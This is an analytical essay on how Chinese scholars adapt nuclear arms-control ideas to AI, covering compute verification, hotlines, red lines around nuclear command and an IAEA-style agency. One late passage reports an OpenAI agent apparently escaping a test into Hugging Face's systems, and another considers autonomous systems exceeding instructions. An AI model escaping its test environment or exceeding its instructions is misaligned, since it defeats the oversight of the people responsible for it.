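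They also argue that the large number of companies involved makes agreements harder to reach and verify. They cite *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre 2023) for the idea that fewer participants are better, but Lamberth and Scharre are counting the countries that must agree, not the companies within them. Lamberth and Scharre do think AI's wide availability would bring in many actors, but a rule limited to the largest training runs would involve far fewer.

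Ding and Jiang present the problem as American secrecy, and recommend that China strengthen its own AI-equipped forces. But everything they say about hidden software would also apply to Chinese systems. Their remedies include international research on making AI easier to understand and control, and technical standards that companies would help write. These measures might reduce fear, but neither government would learn from them what the other had deployed.

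Deception is normal in war, and a state might secretly attack an enemy's sensors, corrupt the data its AI learns from, or label a military site as civilian. Zhu and colleagues leave open the harder question of how anyone would verify a ban on such tricks, and ask scholars and policymakers to answer it. Inspectors could visit a mislabelled building, but corrupted data would be much harder to investigate. The victim might never notice the corruption, and might have to show outsiders its own military data to prove it.

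They are more hopeful about using AI to check compliance with nuclear agreements, for example by finding missile silos in satellite images. But Ding and Jiang see the same ability as a threat, because an enemy that can find China's missiles can also aim at them. This old problem in arms control helps explain why a weaker nuclear power may be wary of transparency.

Other Chinese scholars see mistrust as the main obstacle. Xiao (2025), in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, describes a "security dilemma", in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. There is no binding global treaty on AI and no institution with the authority to enforce one, and each government suspects the other's intentions. She calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward" and suggests starting with less sensitive subjects, such as safety principles and good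 practice. Sun Chenghao writes in the CISS study that mistrust and the difficulty of verifying weapons make it harder for the two countries to discuss military AI.

But verification is most useful to countries that don't trust each other. Washington and Moscow counted each other's missiles because neither would take the other's word. If trust has to come first, the countries that most need inspections will never have them. Xiao's argument explains why governments refuse inspectors better than it justifies postponing work on inspection methods.

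### Accounting for computation

None of these Chinese scholars proposes a technical method for checking how a data centre has used its chips, but researchers elsewhere have begun to. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem much as the IAEA does. Inspectors must check that declared uses of computing power are described accurately and that there are no undeclared uses.

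One of their methods resembles the material balance, but tracks computation instead of plutonium. Suppose a data centre runs 1,000 chips for 100 days, or 100,000 chip-days. Its owner declares 60,000 for training a permitted model, 30,000 for answering users' questions and 5,000 as idle time. That leaves 5,000 chip-days unaccounted for. DeepSeek needed about 116,000 to train V3, so this gap is too small to hide a similar training run. At a site with 100,000 chips, however, the same 5 per cent gap would be 500,000 chip-days, enough for four such runs.

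Power meters would help inspectors estimate how much work the chips had done. Inspectors could check the owner's description of that work by rerunning samples on separate computers that both sides trusted. If the results didn't match, the description would be false or incomplete.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks. Besides power and other physical sensors, inspectors could use security features built into the chips, or devices that record the data passing between them. The other three layers are whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. Each could provide evidence even if another failed.

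These methods address Ding and Jiang's point about complexity fairly well, because an inspector can find out which data and code produced a model, or run an agreed test on it, without understanding how it works. The methods also partly address the objection that software is easy to hide, because training a large model takes thousands of chips, which are visible from outside.

But the technology for checking chips is not ready, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around it until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblowers and interviews need less preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work in a country determined to cheat. Even if inspectors could reliably measure the size of a training run, governments would still have to work out which size was dangerous. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that choosing effective rules is a separate problem, and Su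 and Jia's "common ignorance" still matters there.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine simpler checks that could be in place in about a year. These would check where exported chips are, who is using them and whether the use is forbidden. They would first be used to enforce American export controls, but Avellar and Grunewald think they could later help with international agreements. China would have reason to be suspicious of these checks unless Chinese inspectors could also check American chips.

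### Hidden sites and small models

Checks on declared chips depend on accurate and complete declarations. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses rules that would let data centres run existing models but not train large new ones. It points out that the effectiveness of checks on chips depends on how much of the total chip stock they cover.

Koopmanschap and Barten think enforcement would fail first with hidden chips. They believe inspectors could control a monitored site even with imperfect technology, because they could cut off its power as a last resort. They also think governments can track new chips while so few factories make them. Finding existing chips is harder. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A cluster like the one that trained V3 would fall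 well below that threshold.

Fast technical change therefore remains a serious objection, though not in the form Ding and Jiang describe. Inspectors could still rely on counting chips even if software changed often. But if developers learn to train dangerous models on ever fewer chips, they will eventually be able to do it in buildings that satellites can't distinguish from offices. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out consumer graphics chips, which would make the search harder still if they could also be used to train such models. They also set aside the legal and political objections to letting foreigners inspect data centres or switch them off.

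Monitoring computing power would do little about the tricks Zhu and colleagues describe, because corrupting an enemy's data may need very few chips. It would also miss small models in drones and missiles. Lamberth and Scharre suggest other ways to verify limits on such weapons, including intrusive inspections and rules about features outsiders can observe, such as size and payload. Inspectors could easily check a drone's weight, but they would learn little from it about the software that flies the drone.

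### How much doubt would each side accept?

An inspection that reassures one country may expose the other's secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) examines this problem for a hypothetical agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. The agreement would warn each country of the other's progress without limiting what either could build. But records of chip use could also reveal how a leading laboratory works, or how quickly a country could redirect its computers to military projects.

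Baker and colleagues propose protecting such information with confidential computing and other technical safeguards. Daley doubts these can fully solve the problem, because AI may later let an inspecting country learn more from the same records. He describes a vicious circle in which fear of spying leads a government to share less. Its rival then has more doubts and demands more access, which makes the fear worse. This supports Xiao's view that mistrust is a serious obstacle even when good instruments exist.

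The negotiations for a nuclear test ban show how such doubts can limit an agreement. Scientists in the early 1960s could not always tell an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. By early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three on-site inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected both seismology and how much uncertainty that government would accept. The two governments failed to agree, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

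Daley recommends that scientists test monitoring methods together before governments negotiate. An international group of experts did this for nuclear tests, spending two decades developing ideas that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's monitoring system. He thinks AI researchers would have to work much faster. In the CISS study, Qi Haotian suggests that China and the United States might eventually share limited information about how they test military AI and keep its algorithms safe.

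## Which parts of nuclear experience do Chinese scholars want to keep?

Many Chinese scholars who doubt that export controls or inspectors can contain AI still borrow from other parts of nuclear experience. They take most from crisis management, especially hotlines and warnings of accidents. They take less from arms control and little from nonproliferation, whose restrictions on technology they mostly leave out.

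### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Several of these ideas come from a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security between Tsinghua's CISS and Brookings, a Washington think tank. The dialogue began in October 2019 and had reached its fourteenth round by June 2026, according to CISS. Zhu Rongsheng drew on the first five rounds in *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* ("The challenges of military AI and how China and the United States might respond together", 2021). He found that the participating military and diplomatic veterans worried about a war that neither government intended. He also cited a RAND war game in which both countries had deployed large numbers of unmanned systems in East Asia. Events in the game moved fast, the two sides barely communicated, and they lost control of the crisis, which became a local war.

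Zhu wanted the two governments to agree on limits to military AI and discuss the subject in official talks. He also suggested that Chinese and American scholars write a joint glossary of AI terms, as they had done for nuclear security. If negotiators understand the same word differently, they can sign an agreement that fails in a crisis.

In the end the two teams wrote separate glossaries. The American one, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), has since gained ten terms. Parallel lists show where the two sides' meanings differ, but not which meaning a treaty would use.

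Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) says the dialogue has depended on mutual interest, not mutual trust. This is hard to reconcile with Xiao Qian's view that rebuilding trust is the only way forward, since her own centre has kept the talks going for seven years without much trust.

### The arms-control options

The 2023 survey by Zhu and colleagues covers a wide range of arms-control options for AI, but most of them come from foreign specialists. The American analyst Greg Allen, for example, recommended unilateral restraint. He cited the 1969 American decision to stop developing offensive biological weapons, which the United States could give up because its nuclear forces already deterred a biological attack. He thought the United States could also do without AI weapons that might endanger its own territory.

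Other specialists in the survey looked to nuclear arms control. Some expected AI agreements to take many years of talks, as the American-Soviet ones did. The German researchers Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer wanted the great powers to agree on minimum restraints sooner. They considered a treaty limiting AI weapons, a non-binding code of conduct based on the laws of war, and a deal among the leading powers to restrict one kind of weapon. They thought governments could pursue all three at once.

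Another proposal would permit defensive autonomous weapons and restrict offensive ones, using range, ammunition and degree of autonomy to tell them apart. Autonomy would be the hardest to check, because it depends on software.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that great-power restraint, campaigns for a ban and researchers' ethics will all influence the rules, and that no single approach will dominate soon. They urge the AI powers to agree on limits while they still can, and to begin confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make each side's behaviour easier to predict.

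They also suggested that China and the United States might both promise not to hand nuclear command and control to AI. Twenty months later, in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement is narrower than the article's proposal, because command and control also includes the sensors that warn of an attack and the networks that carry orders. Under the agreement, a president could still decide to use nuclear weapons because of a false alarm from an AI system.

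### Red lines around nuclear command

In September 2026, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan and Melanie Sisson of Brookings, who both took part in the dialogue, proposed ways to build on that agreement. Their essays appeared together as Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, about two weeks before Xi met President Trump in Washington. According to Baptista and Chen's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Jiang wants explicit red lines that stop AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He also wants protections for critical infrastructure, including energy, finance and healthcare. Sisson would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.

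Both are trying to prevent an accident in which an autonomous system malfunctions, exceeds its instructions or falls under an intruder's control, and then breaks into a nuclear network. The country under attack might have only minutes to work out whether its rival ordered the attack. A rule that only humans may start such an attack makes the accident less likely, though it doesn't stop a government from ordering one.

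Jiang had gone further in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies* (2026), a paper for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a Seoul group that works on nuclear risks. He suggested that the two countries explore a promise not to attack each other's AI systems in nuclear command at all, whether by hacking them or corrupting their data.

This is arms control, and Jiang acknowledges a difficulty with it. Nuclear command networks can run through satellites and other equipment that also serve civilians or conventional forces. An attacker can spare this equipment only if it knows which equipment to avoid, but a government that identifies it gives its rival a list of targets. India and Pakistan accepted that risk in a 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of them every year. But most of these installations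 are large fixed sites, which are harder to hide than a military channel on a commercial satellite.

Jiang also wants to ban unmanned vehicles from carrying nuclear weapons. China and the United States would first keep such vehicles out of places like the Taiwan Strait and the South China Sea, then consult other countries, and eventually discuss a worldwide treaty. This is the closest of his proposals to Cold War arms control, since it would prohibit a type of weapon. It is also one of the hardest to carry out. Observers may be able to tell that an aircraft is unmanned, but not whether it is carrying a nuclear weapon. A worldwide ban would also need Russia, which has been developing a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon.

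The ban would not apply to the kind of crewed aircraft using AI that worried Zhu in 2021. He complained that American officials promised to keep AI out of launch decisions while the air force was installing it in the nuclear-capable B-2 bomber. Sun Chenghao accepts that a total ban on AI in nuclear command is unrealistic, and wants the two countries to find red lines acceptable to both.

### What counts as human control?

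Jiang's second request in September was for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", which is groundwork for arms control. Without one, he argues, the two countries could use the phrase to justify very different amounts of machine autonomy. If an AI system draws up a list of targets and an officer approves it after 20 seconds, one government might call this human control and the other might not. A useful definition would have to settle how much time and information the officer needs, and whether he or she could realistically refuse.

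Jiang's reading of the 2024 agreement shows how easily interpretations could diverge. He says its aim is to prevent unauthorised decisions by people as well as machines, and so to secure the national leadership's "absolute control" of nuclear weapons. On this reading, a general who launched a missile without permission would violate the principle of human control just as a computer would, which someone who sees the principle mainly as a safeguard against machines could miss.

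Lonergan (2026) reports in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the Chinese account of Trump and Xi's talks went beyond nuclear weapons and affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". This is far broader than the 2024 promise, but also vaguer.

The two governments used different names for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that they agreed to hold regular talks, which the White House called the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council called the "AI Dialogue". They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting "SI incidents" in the American text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one. The difference may be only a matter of taste, since "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. However, "superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability, so an official could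 reasonably wonder whether a faulty targeting program would count as an SI incident.

### Will anyone answer the hotline?

Jiang's third proposal in September was a military hotline for AI incidents. He fears that one country's defensive AI will respond automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country will take the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understands what happened. With a hotline, a government could say that an operation was accidental or unauthorised, or that it was still investigating. In a June article for China-US Focus, Qi Haotian similarly warned that without good communication, fighting at machine speed could turn an isolated incident into a confrontation that commanders can't contain.

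The Cold War hotline also removed most of the delay in communication between Washington and Moscow. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, cables between them routinely took several hours to transmit, according to another article in China-US Focus.

But the delay between Washington and Beijing may come from how China makes decisions. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, whom Baptista and Chen quote, doubts the value of the existing military hotline. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls about a Chinese balloon over the United States. Freeman says that junior officers have little freedom to act, and that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which may take days. A new line would not help much in the crises Jiang worries about, which last minutes, if Chinese officials had to wait days for permission to use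 it.

Sun and Zhou Bo have made suggestions that would partly meet this objection, although neither was answering Freeman. On the day Trump and Xi met, Sun said in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) that the two countries could name the departments responsible and decide which incidents require notification. Zhou, a retired Chinese colonel who is also at CISS, proposed a crisis channel with clear conditions for when one side should contact the other. If the leaders approved such conditions in advance, a duty officer could make or take a call without first asking for the leadership's view of the incident.

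This would probably work best for minor incidents. In a crisis as tense as the balloon crisis, leaders may still want to decide for themselves whether to talk, regardless of the rules. That is a serious weakness, but a channel that handled only small accidents would still be worth having, because small accidents can grow into large ones.

Xiao is more cautious about how much to build at once. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (*Foreign Policy*, 2026), she would begin with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and let them develop into a fuller crisis mechanism. She wants the two countries to tell each other about serious AI-enabled cyber incidents, large failures that affect critical infrastructure, and unexpected behaviour by frontier models. She also suggests listing kinds of infrastructure both sides would protect, and drawing up voluntary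 "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities, which are a softer version of Jiang's red lines.

Xiao criticises both governments. She writes that the United States wants to discuss shared risks while it expands sanctions and export controls. She also writes that China has called for serious technical talks but has not publicly set out an agenda, which leaves the United States to shape much of the discussion. Scholars at Chinese institutes rarely say this about their own government in a foreign magazine, so her complaint is probably sincere.

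The September agreement resembles what these scholars had asked for, but they may not have caused it. American officials gave the Chinese vice premier the proposals for talks and incident notification shortly before the leaders met, and neither government has publicly endorsed the Brookings-Tsinghua proposals. Lonergan considers the agreement confidence-building rather than arms control because it doesn't restrict either country's AI or include verification.

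There is a case for keeping it that way at first. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* warned in July against treating the official dialogue as a negotiation over limits on AI. One former American official had wanted an agreement placing "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Beijing would have good reason to distrust such an offer, and a dispute over it could also delay the contact points.

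The details that Sun and Zhou asked for were still missing in mid-November. The first talks were due that month, but neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

### What a country can do alone

Some nuclear precautions require no agreement. In *What is nuclear order?* (2026), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Jiang recommends "fail-safe" reviews for cases where negotiation is impossible. In these reviews, a government examines its own nuclear forces for ways that an accident, an error or an intruder could cause a launch. But he doubts that traditional arms control can cope with technologies so hard to verify.

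In his paper for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, Jiang writes that such a review might lead to measures such as backup systems, tests of AI weapons, and switches that shut a system down. He proposes that the two countries share whatever experience they can discuss openly. A review is the easiest of his borrowings from nuclear practice to adopt, because it requires neither trust nor inspectors. But if a country keeps its review secret, it becomes safer without reassuring anyone else.

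Jiang also reports that some Chinese experts believe a promise never to use nuclear weapons first would reduce the dangers from AI "at their root", because a country that will only retaliate can keep its command system simpler and take longer to decide. The reasoning is sound as long as the country's weapons would survive a first strike. But Jiang writes that AI-assisted satellites may make hidden weapons easier to find, which would make their survival less likely. China has had a no-first-use policy since 1964 and the United States has never had one, so adopting it would require a change from Washington but not from Beijing.

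Jiang's proposals for AI leave out the NPT's separate class of countries that must do without the technology. In the *Bulletin*, he notes the treaty's inequality and recalls that China regarded it as a tool of American and Soviet hegemony for most of the Cold War. China later joined because it saw that proliferation threatened its own peaceful development and that staying outside the treaty was hurting it diplomatically. Jiang supports nonproliferation for nuclear weapons, but for AI he recommends talks among the nuclear powers, with technical experts and private companies taking part.

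### Nonproliferation without export controls

Liao Fan, who directs the Institute of World Economics and Politics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, is unusual in naming nonproliferation as a model. In a commentary published on 9 September 2026 in *Guangming Daily*, a state-run newspaper, he suggested that countries explore cooperation "inspired by" the nuclear nonproliferation regimes to monitor the misuse of AI and share information about it. He was concerned about criminals and terrorists who use open models or commercial services for cyberattacks, deepfakes or dangerous materials. The headline of an English report on the commentary, *Treat AI Like Nukes* (2026), also said that Beijing was demanding UN controls, but Liao is a scholar and was not announcing government policy.

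Since 1995, governments have voluntarily reported lost and stolen radioactive material to an IAEA database, which helps police in other countries know what to look for. The AI equivalent might be a warning that a criminal group has found a way to use a certain model to hack into hospital computer systems.

Such sharing would leave out most of what makes nuclear nonproliferation effective, including safeguards and export limits. Liao seems to intend this. In the same commentary, he attacks American technology restrictions and urges governments not to stretch the idea of national security until it blocks other countries' development. His proposal is therefore closer to police cooperation than to the NPT. It has more in common with Zheng Lefeng's redefinition of nonproliferation as joint action against the worst uses of AI than with Sun's export controls.

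Jiang also sees a model in the Nuclear Security Summits, which world leaders held between 2010 and 2016 to keep nuclear material away from terrorists. He notes that China and the United States also worked together on a nuclear security training centre, and he proposes that they offer similar training to prevent the misuse of AI. He also suggests that each use its influence with a nuclear-armed state outside the NPT, China with Pakistan and the United States with India, to help prevent an accidental nuclear crisis involving AI. Training guards to protect stored uranium is a more clearly defined task than training officials to prevent misuse of software that anyone can download, so the nuclear training model would need considerable adaptation.

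### Would any two armed rivals want these measures?

Most of these proposals would make sense even if AI had nothing in common with nuclear technology. Xiao recommends contact points, incident reports and protected infrastructure in an article that never mentions nuclear weapons. Her argument assumes only that two rivals might mistake an accident for an attack. Washington and Moscow first used their hotline in a crisis during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, which was fought with conventional weapons. In 1972 they agreed on rules to stop their warships from colliding or appearing to threaten each other, because an accident at sea could also start a war. Jiang himself borrows from outside the nuclear field, suggesting that rules for accidents involving unmanned equipment might follow the aviation industry's procedures for investigating crashes.

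The red lines around nuclear command concern nuclear weapons, but they don't depend on the analogy either. They are needed because AI may be connected to nuclear weapons, whether or not it resembles them. Su and Jia could support all of Jiang's September proposals and still call the nuclear analogy a trap.

The analogy matters more for proposals that would limit weapons or keep technology from others. A ban on unmanned nuclear carriers assumes that a government can check which vehicles its rival has and what they carry, as it could with missiles. Liao's proposal would depend on the analogy only if governments went beyond sharing information and tried to stop dangerous models from spreading. They would then need something they could control the way they control uranium, and Chinese scholars disagree about whether advanced chips are a good enough substitute.

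Nuclear history is still useful for the other measures because it provides decades of evidence about how they work between hostile governments. But it can also mislead, for example about hotlines. In a nuclear crisis, each leader can usually find out what his own forces have done because the government owns the weapons. An AI incident might begin inside a company, as when an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Xiao, who mentions that case, points out that companies and universities have much of the expertise while governments have the authority to act. A president using the hotline might therefore know nothing about the incident. An AI hotline would need something the 1963 hotline did not, such as a requirement that companies promptly tell their own government when a model gets out of control.

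## Do Chinese scholars think an agency modelled on the IAEA would work?

Chinese scholars who write about international AI institutions tend to want them to adopt the IAEA's less prominent functions. They would have international bodies, usually within the United Nations, assess AI's risks, align technical standards, help poorer countries and pass on warnings. They write much less about inspectors, and even less about who would act against a country that broke the rules.

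### What would an "IAEA for AI" do?

The IAEA does at least six things that an AI agency might copy:

- It gathers scientific knowledge about nuclear technology and publishes it.
- It writes safety standards, which states are mostly free to adopt or ignore.
- It gives technical aid, for example by training hospital staff to treat cancer with radiation.
- It passes on reports of accidents. Under a 1986 convention, which states negotiated after the Chernobyl disaster, a government must give notice of an accident that could spread radiation abroad.
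- It inspects nuclear material and plants.
- It can withdraw its help from a country that breaks the rules and report that country to the UN Security Council, as it reported Iran in 2006.

These functions require very different things from governments. A scientific panel can work from published research, but an inspector needs the right to enter a data centre, and enforcement works only if other countries act on what the inspector finds. Someone who supports the first four functions may still think the last two are impossible.

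### Advice, standards and warnings

Gui Changni (2024) makes the most detailed proposal for scientific assessment, in *人工智能全球治理机制复合体构建探析* ("Building a regime complex for global AI governance"). Gui is a senior engineer at the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, a state body that tests technology products for security flaws. Gui proposes two centres at the United Nations. An assessment centre would explain new advances to policymakers and the public, so that governments could start from the same facts. A transparency centre would collect information from governments about their AI regulations and from companies about their advanced civilian research.

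Companies would report to Gui's transparency centre much as states make declarations under nuclear safeguards, but Gui does not propose that anyone check the reports.

The United Nations has since created something like the assessment centre. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up an independent scientific panel to assess AI's risks, opportunities and effects, and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments can discuss policy. Jiang Tianjiao and Jiang Junji (2026), both of Fudan University, describe these bodies in *以联合国为"主渠道"的全球人工智能治理进程* ("Global AI governance with the United Nations as the 'main channel'"). This arrangement is more like the climate panel that Guterres mentioned in 2023 than the IAEA.

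On standards, Gui wants a new organisation that would bring together governments, companies and researchers. Feng Shuai and Zhang Tianyu of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies put more emphasis on existing organisations. They argue, in the first issue of a series from Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026), that technical bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization have real authority over AI because their standards affect how engineers design algorithms and handle data. Diplomats may then end up negotiating over rules that engineers have already written.

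In another article in the same issue, Li Yan, who directs CICIR's institute for science, technology and cyber security, recommends starting with subjects on which governments already agree, including a common scale for grading AI risks and shared methods for testing large models. Li also wants a global early-warning system that uses AI tools to detect automated cyberattacks, deepfakes and tampering with models in real time. Gui is more cautious and suggests that the major powers begin with narrow, informal arrangements for sharing information, then try joint early warning.

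Warnings may be harder to organise for AI than for reactors. Workers at a Swedish power station detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government announced the accident. If a company loses control of a model inside its own network, people in other countries may have nothing to detect. An AI warning system would therefore depend more on governments and companies choosing to report problems, or on monitoring they may not want to allow.

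### Who would inspect, and who would enforce?

Li comes closest to describing an inspecting agency. The article divides the most serious dangers by "red lines" and "yellow lines". A model crosses a red line if it could credibly cause mass deaths or social collapse, paralyse critical infrastructure, or threaten human existence. Its developer must then stop research and deployment at once, and a third party must verify the danger. A model crosses a yellow line if it shows abnormal abilities or exceeds its permitted limits. It then needs a full assessment and closer monitoring, and its developer must restrict its use.

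Li calls for mandatory controls but does not say who would decide whether a model had crossed a red line, choose the third party or make a company stop. Without an international body, the developer's own government would probably do all three. Rival governments would have little reason to believe that government's verdict, especially if the company also supplied its armed forces. Li's red lines seem to need something like an inspection agency, although Li never mentions the IAEA in the article and warns against letting any single actor monopolise the debate on governance.

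Gui also mentions verification, but as part of the testing a country does before putting a system into use. Gui's example is a US Department of Homeland Security plan for the department's own AI systems, which involves no foreign inspectors. Lang Ping and Zhang Mengxi, who examined 911 publications on AI from seven Western think tanks for the Fudan series, expect model verification to remain a subject on which China and the West can hold limited talks. Such talks would fall far short of setting up an inspectorate.

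Another obstacle is that the United Nations deals with military and civilian AI separately, as Xu Peixi of the Communication University of China explains in the same series. Governments discuss autonomous weapons in disarmament talks, where they disagree even about whether to have a treaty. They left military uses out of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement that covers AI. Jiang and Jiang add that the new panel and dialogue also cover only non-military subjects.

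This split would limit an AI agency more than it limits the IAEA. Nothing goes missing when a model is copied, so a civilian AI agency could check everything within its remit and still learn nothing about military use.

Scholars who consider enforcement mostly complain that current rules are weak. Gui points to UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which 193 countries adopted, though fewer than a quarter of them had worked with UNESCO on tools to put it into practice. Gui proposes combining a few binding laws with voluntary rules that governments can change quickly.

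Xue Lan of Tsinghua relies on reputation for enforcement. He told *People's Daily* in July 2026 that a country refusing to carry out a UN measure would face moral condemnation, in an interview published in English by Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter about China. The IAEA can report a country to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions on Iran after such a report. An AI agency that copied this method could threaten almost every country except China and the United States, the two that lead in AI, because each can veto a Council resolution. Moral condemnation seems much weaker than sanctions, but it applies to both countries.

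### The verdicts compared

Su and Jia give a direct verdict on the nuclear model. For most of the other scholars, the verdict in the last column of the table is an inference from what they propose. "Partly useful" means the scholars support some of the IAEA's functions, whether or not they cite the agency as a precedent.

| Scholar and institution | Source and date | Functions supported | Inspection and enforcement | Verdict on an IAEA-style agency |
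|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gui, China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center | Journal article, 2024 | Assessment, standards, technical aid, early warning | Some binding law; verification only in domestic testing | Partly useful |
| Su and Jia, Shanghai Jiao Tong University | Journal article, 2025 | Risk assessment, technical and ethical standards | Against centralised control on the nuclear pattern | Misconceived |
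| Lu Chuanying, Tongji University | Chapter in CISS study, March 2026 | Minimum standards for reviewing open models | Binding international agreement | Prefers another precedent, the Montreal Protocol |
| Jiang and Jiang, Fudan University | Journal article, 2026 | Assessment, standards, technical aid | Regard the lack of binding tools as a weakness | Partly useful |
| Li, CICIR | Article in Fudan series, 2026 | Assessment, standards, technical aid, early warning | Third-party verification and compulsory pauses, with no agency named | Partly useful |
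| Feng and Zhang, Shanghai Institutes for International Studies | Article in Fudan series, 2026 | Standards, technical aid, coordination | Regard weak execution as a limit of existing bodies | No direct verdict; would integrate existing bodies |
| Xue, Tsinghua University | Newspaper interview, July 2026 | Practical cooperation and help for poorer countries | Moral pressure | No direct verdict |
| Liao Fan, Chinese Academy of Social Sciences | Newspaper commentary, September 2026 | Monitoring misuse and sharing information | Against using security to justify technology restrictions | Partly useful |

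Nobody in the table calls an inspecting agency workable, but eight entries are too few to show that nobody in China does. Li's article is the only one from CICIR and does not establish what the institute's other researchers think. Su and Jia published in a Peking University journal but teach elsewhere. The entries also differ in weight, since a newspaper interview gives a scholar little room to discuss how inspections would work.

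There is some support in China for a new international body, though not for a specific kind. Yan Shaohua and Yang Zhao, who compared European and American regulation in the same journal issue as Gui's article, conclude that China should help to establish a multilateral mechanism or organisation for AI. They do not say whether it should carry out inspections. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 is similarly unspecific, and supports discussing an international AI institution within the United Nations. A Chinese scholar could propose an agency without contradicting official policy, but a proposal to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres would go well beyond it.

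### One agency or many institutions?

The main theoretical argument against a central agency uses the idea of a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions that govern one subject with no single body in charge. The American scholars Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term in 2004 in a study of plant genetic resources. Robert Keohane and Victor later described such arrangements as falling between a fully integrated system and a fragmented one.

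Lu Chuanying and the American researcher John Mallery applied the idea of a regime complex to AI in a 2018 article in the Chinese journal 国际观察 ("International Observation"). Su and Jia cite the article, and so does Gui, who uses it to define AI's regime complex as a loose coupling of different mechanisms and then asks how governments could make it work better.

Gui counts more than 50 active initiatives on AI safety and governance. They often borrow from one another. The G7's Hiroshima Process, for example, took its core provisions from principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, had already agreed. But overlapping institutions can also contradict each other, and a government or company can take its business to whichever one suits it best. Gui wants to reduce this confusion by dividing the work:

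- Companies would take the lead on algorithms and data, because they understand them best.
- Companies and neutral professional bodies would develop ethical rules.
- Governments and international organisations would set legal principles and assign responsibility.

Membership would also vary with the problem. The whole United Nations might discuss how to spread AI's benefits, while a smaller group dealt with a particular military risk. Gui would still make the United Nations an "umbrella" over the other institutions, with the assessment and transparency centres as the core of the system.

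Su and Jia use the same idea to argue against the nuclear model. They think nuclear technology requires a central authority because the danger is concentrated and well understood, while AI's scattered and uncertain risks suit a regime complex. They cite the very different regulations that the European Union, the United States, Britain and China are developing, and see no good reason to expect the differences to disappear. They also cite the many methods regulators are trying, such as grading risks, auditing companies and letting firms test products under supervision. They think this variety makes AI governance much richer than nuclear control, which follows a single logic.

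A 2024 article by Feng and two colleagues supports the prediction that national differences will last. In their view, the United States gives priority to preserving its power; the European Union, Britain and India to safety; and China, Japan and Russia to development. They argue that a government finds it difficult to change course once it has built laws and agencies around one aim. This classification flatters China, whose government also cares about power and safety, but the argument about changing course is plausible.

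None of this shows that a central agency would be undesirable. Su and Jia describe how countries govern AI now, and a patchwork may exist because governments have not yet agreed on anything better. Nuclear governance was also a patchwork in 1956, before the IAEA began work. The United States was signing agreements with the countries it helped, each with its own inspection terms, and western European countries were setting up their own inspectorate, Euratom. The IAEA later took over many of the American inspections.

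Su and Jia also make nuclear governance look simpler than it is. The IAEA works alongside Euratom, several regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons, a group of exporting countries that coordinates controls on nuclear trade, and a separate organisation that monitors nuclear tests. Nuclear governance is therefore a regime complex that includes a strong agency. An AI agency could likewise do one job, such as checking the largest training runs, and leave deepfakes, copyright and medical software to other bodies. Su and Jia's conclusion leaves room for such an agency, since they hope dialogue will turn today's many experiments into a global system that countries broadly accept.

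Gui gives better reasons to doubt that an agency will come soon. Governments do not want to surrender much sovereignty to a specialised AI body, so they add AI to the work of organisations they already know, such as the G7 and the G20. Rivalry between the major powers makes a single framework still less likely. Central institutions can also be slow, and Gui notes that AI went into large-scale use within a year, whereas the internet took seven. An accident could make governments more willing to give up sovereignty, and an agency with a narrow task might avoid being slow.

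### The United Nations as the "main channel"

Beijing says that the United Nations should be the "main channel" for governing AI. Jiang and Jiang want it to connect separate institutions, make their rules more compatible and ensure that developing countries can take part. They explain that being the main channel does not mean having exclusive authority. The UN would do more than arrange technical cooperation, but it could not give orders.

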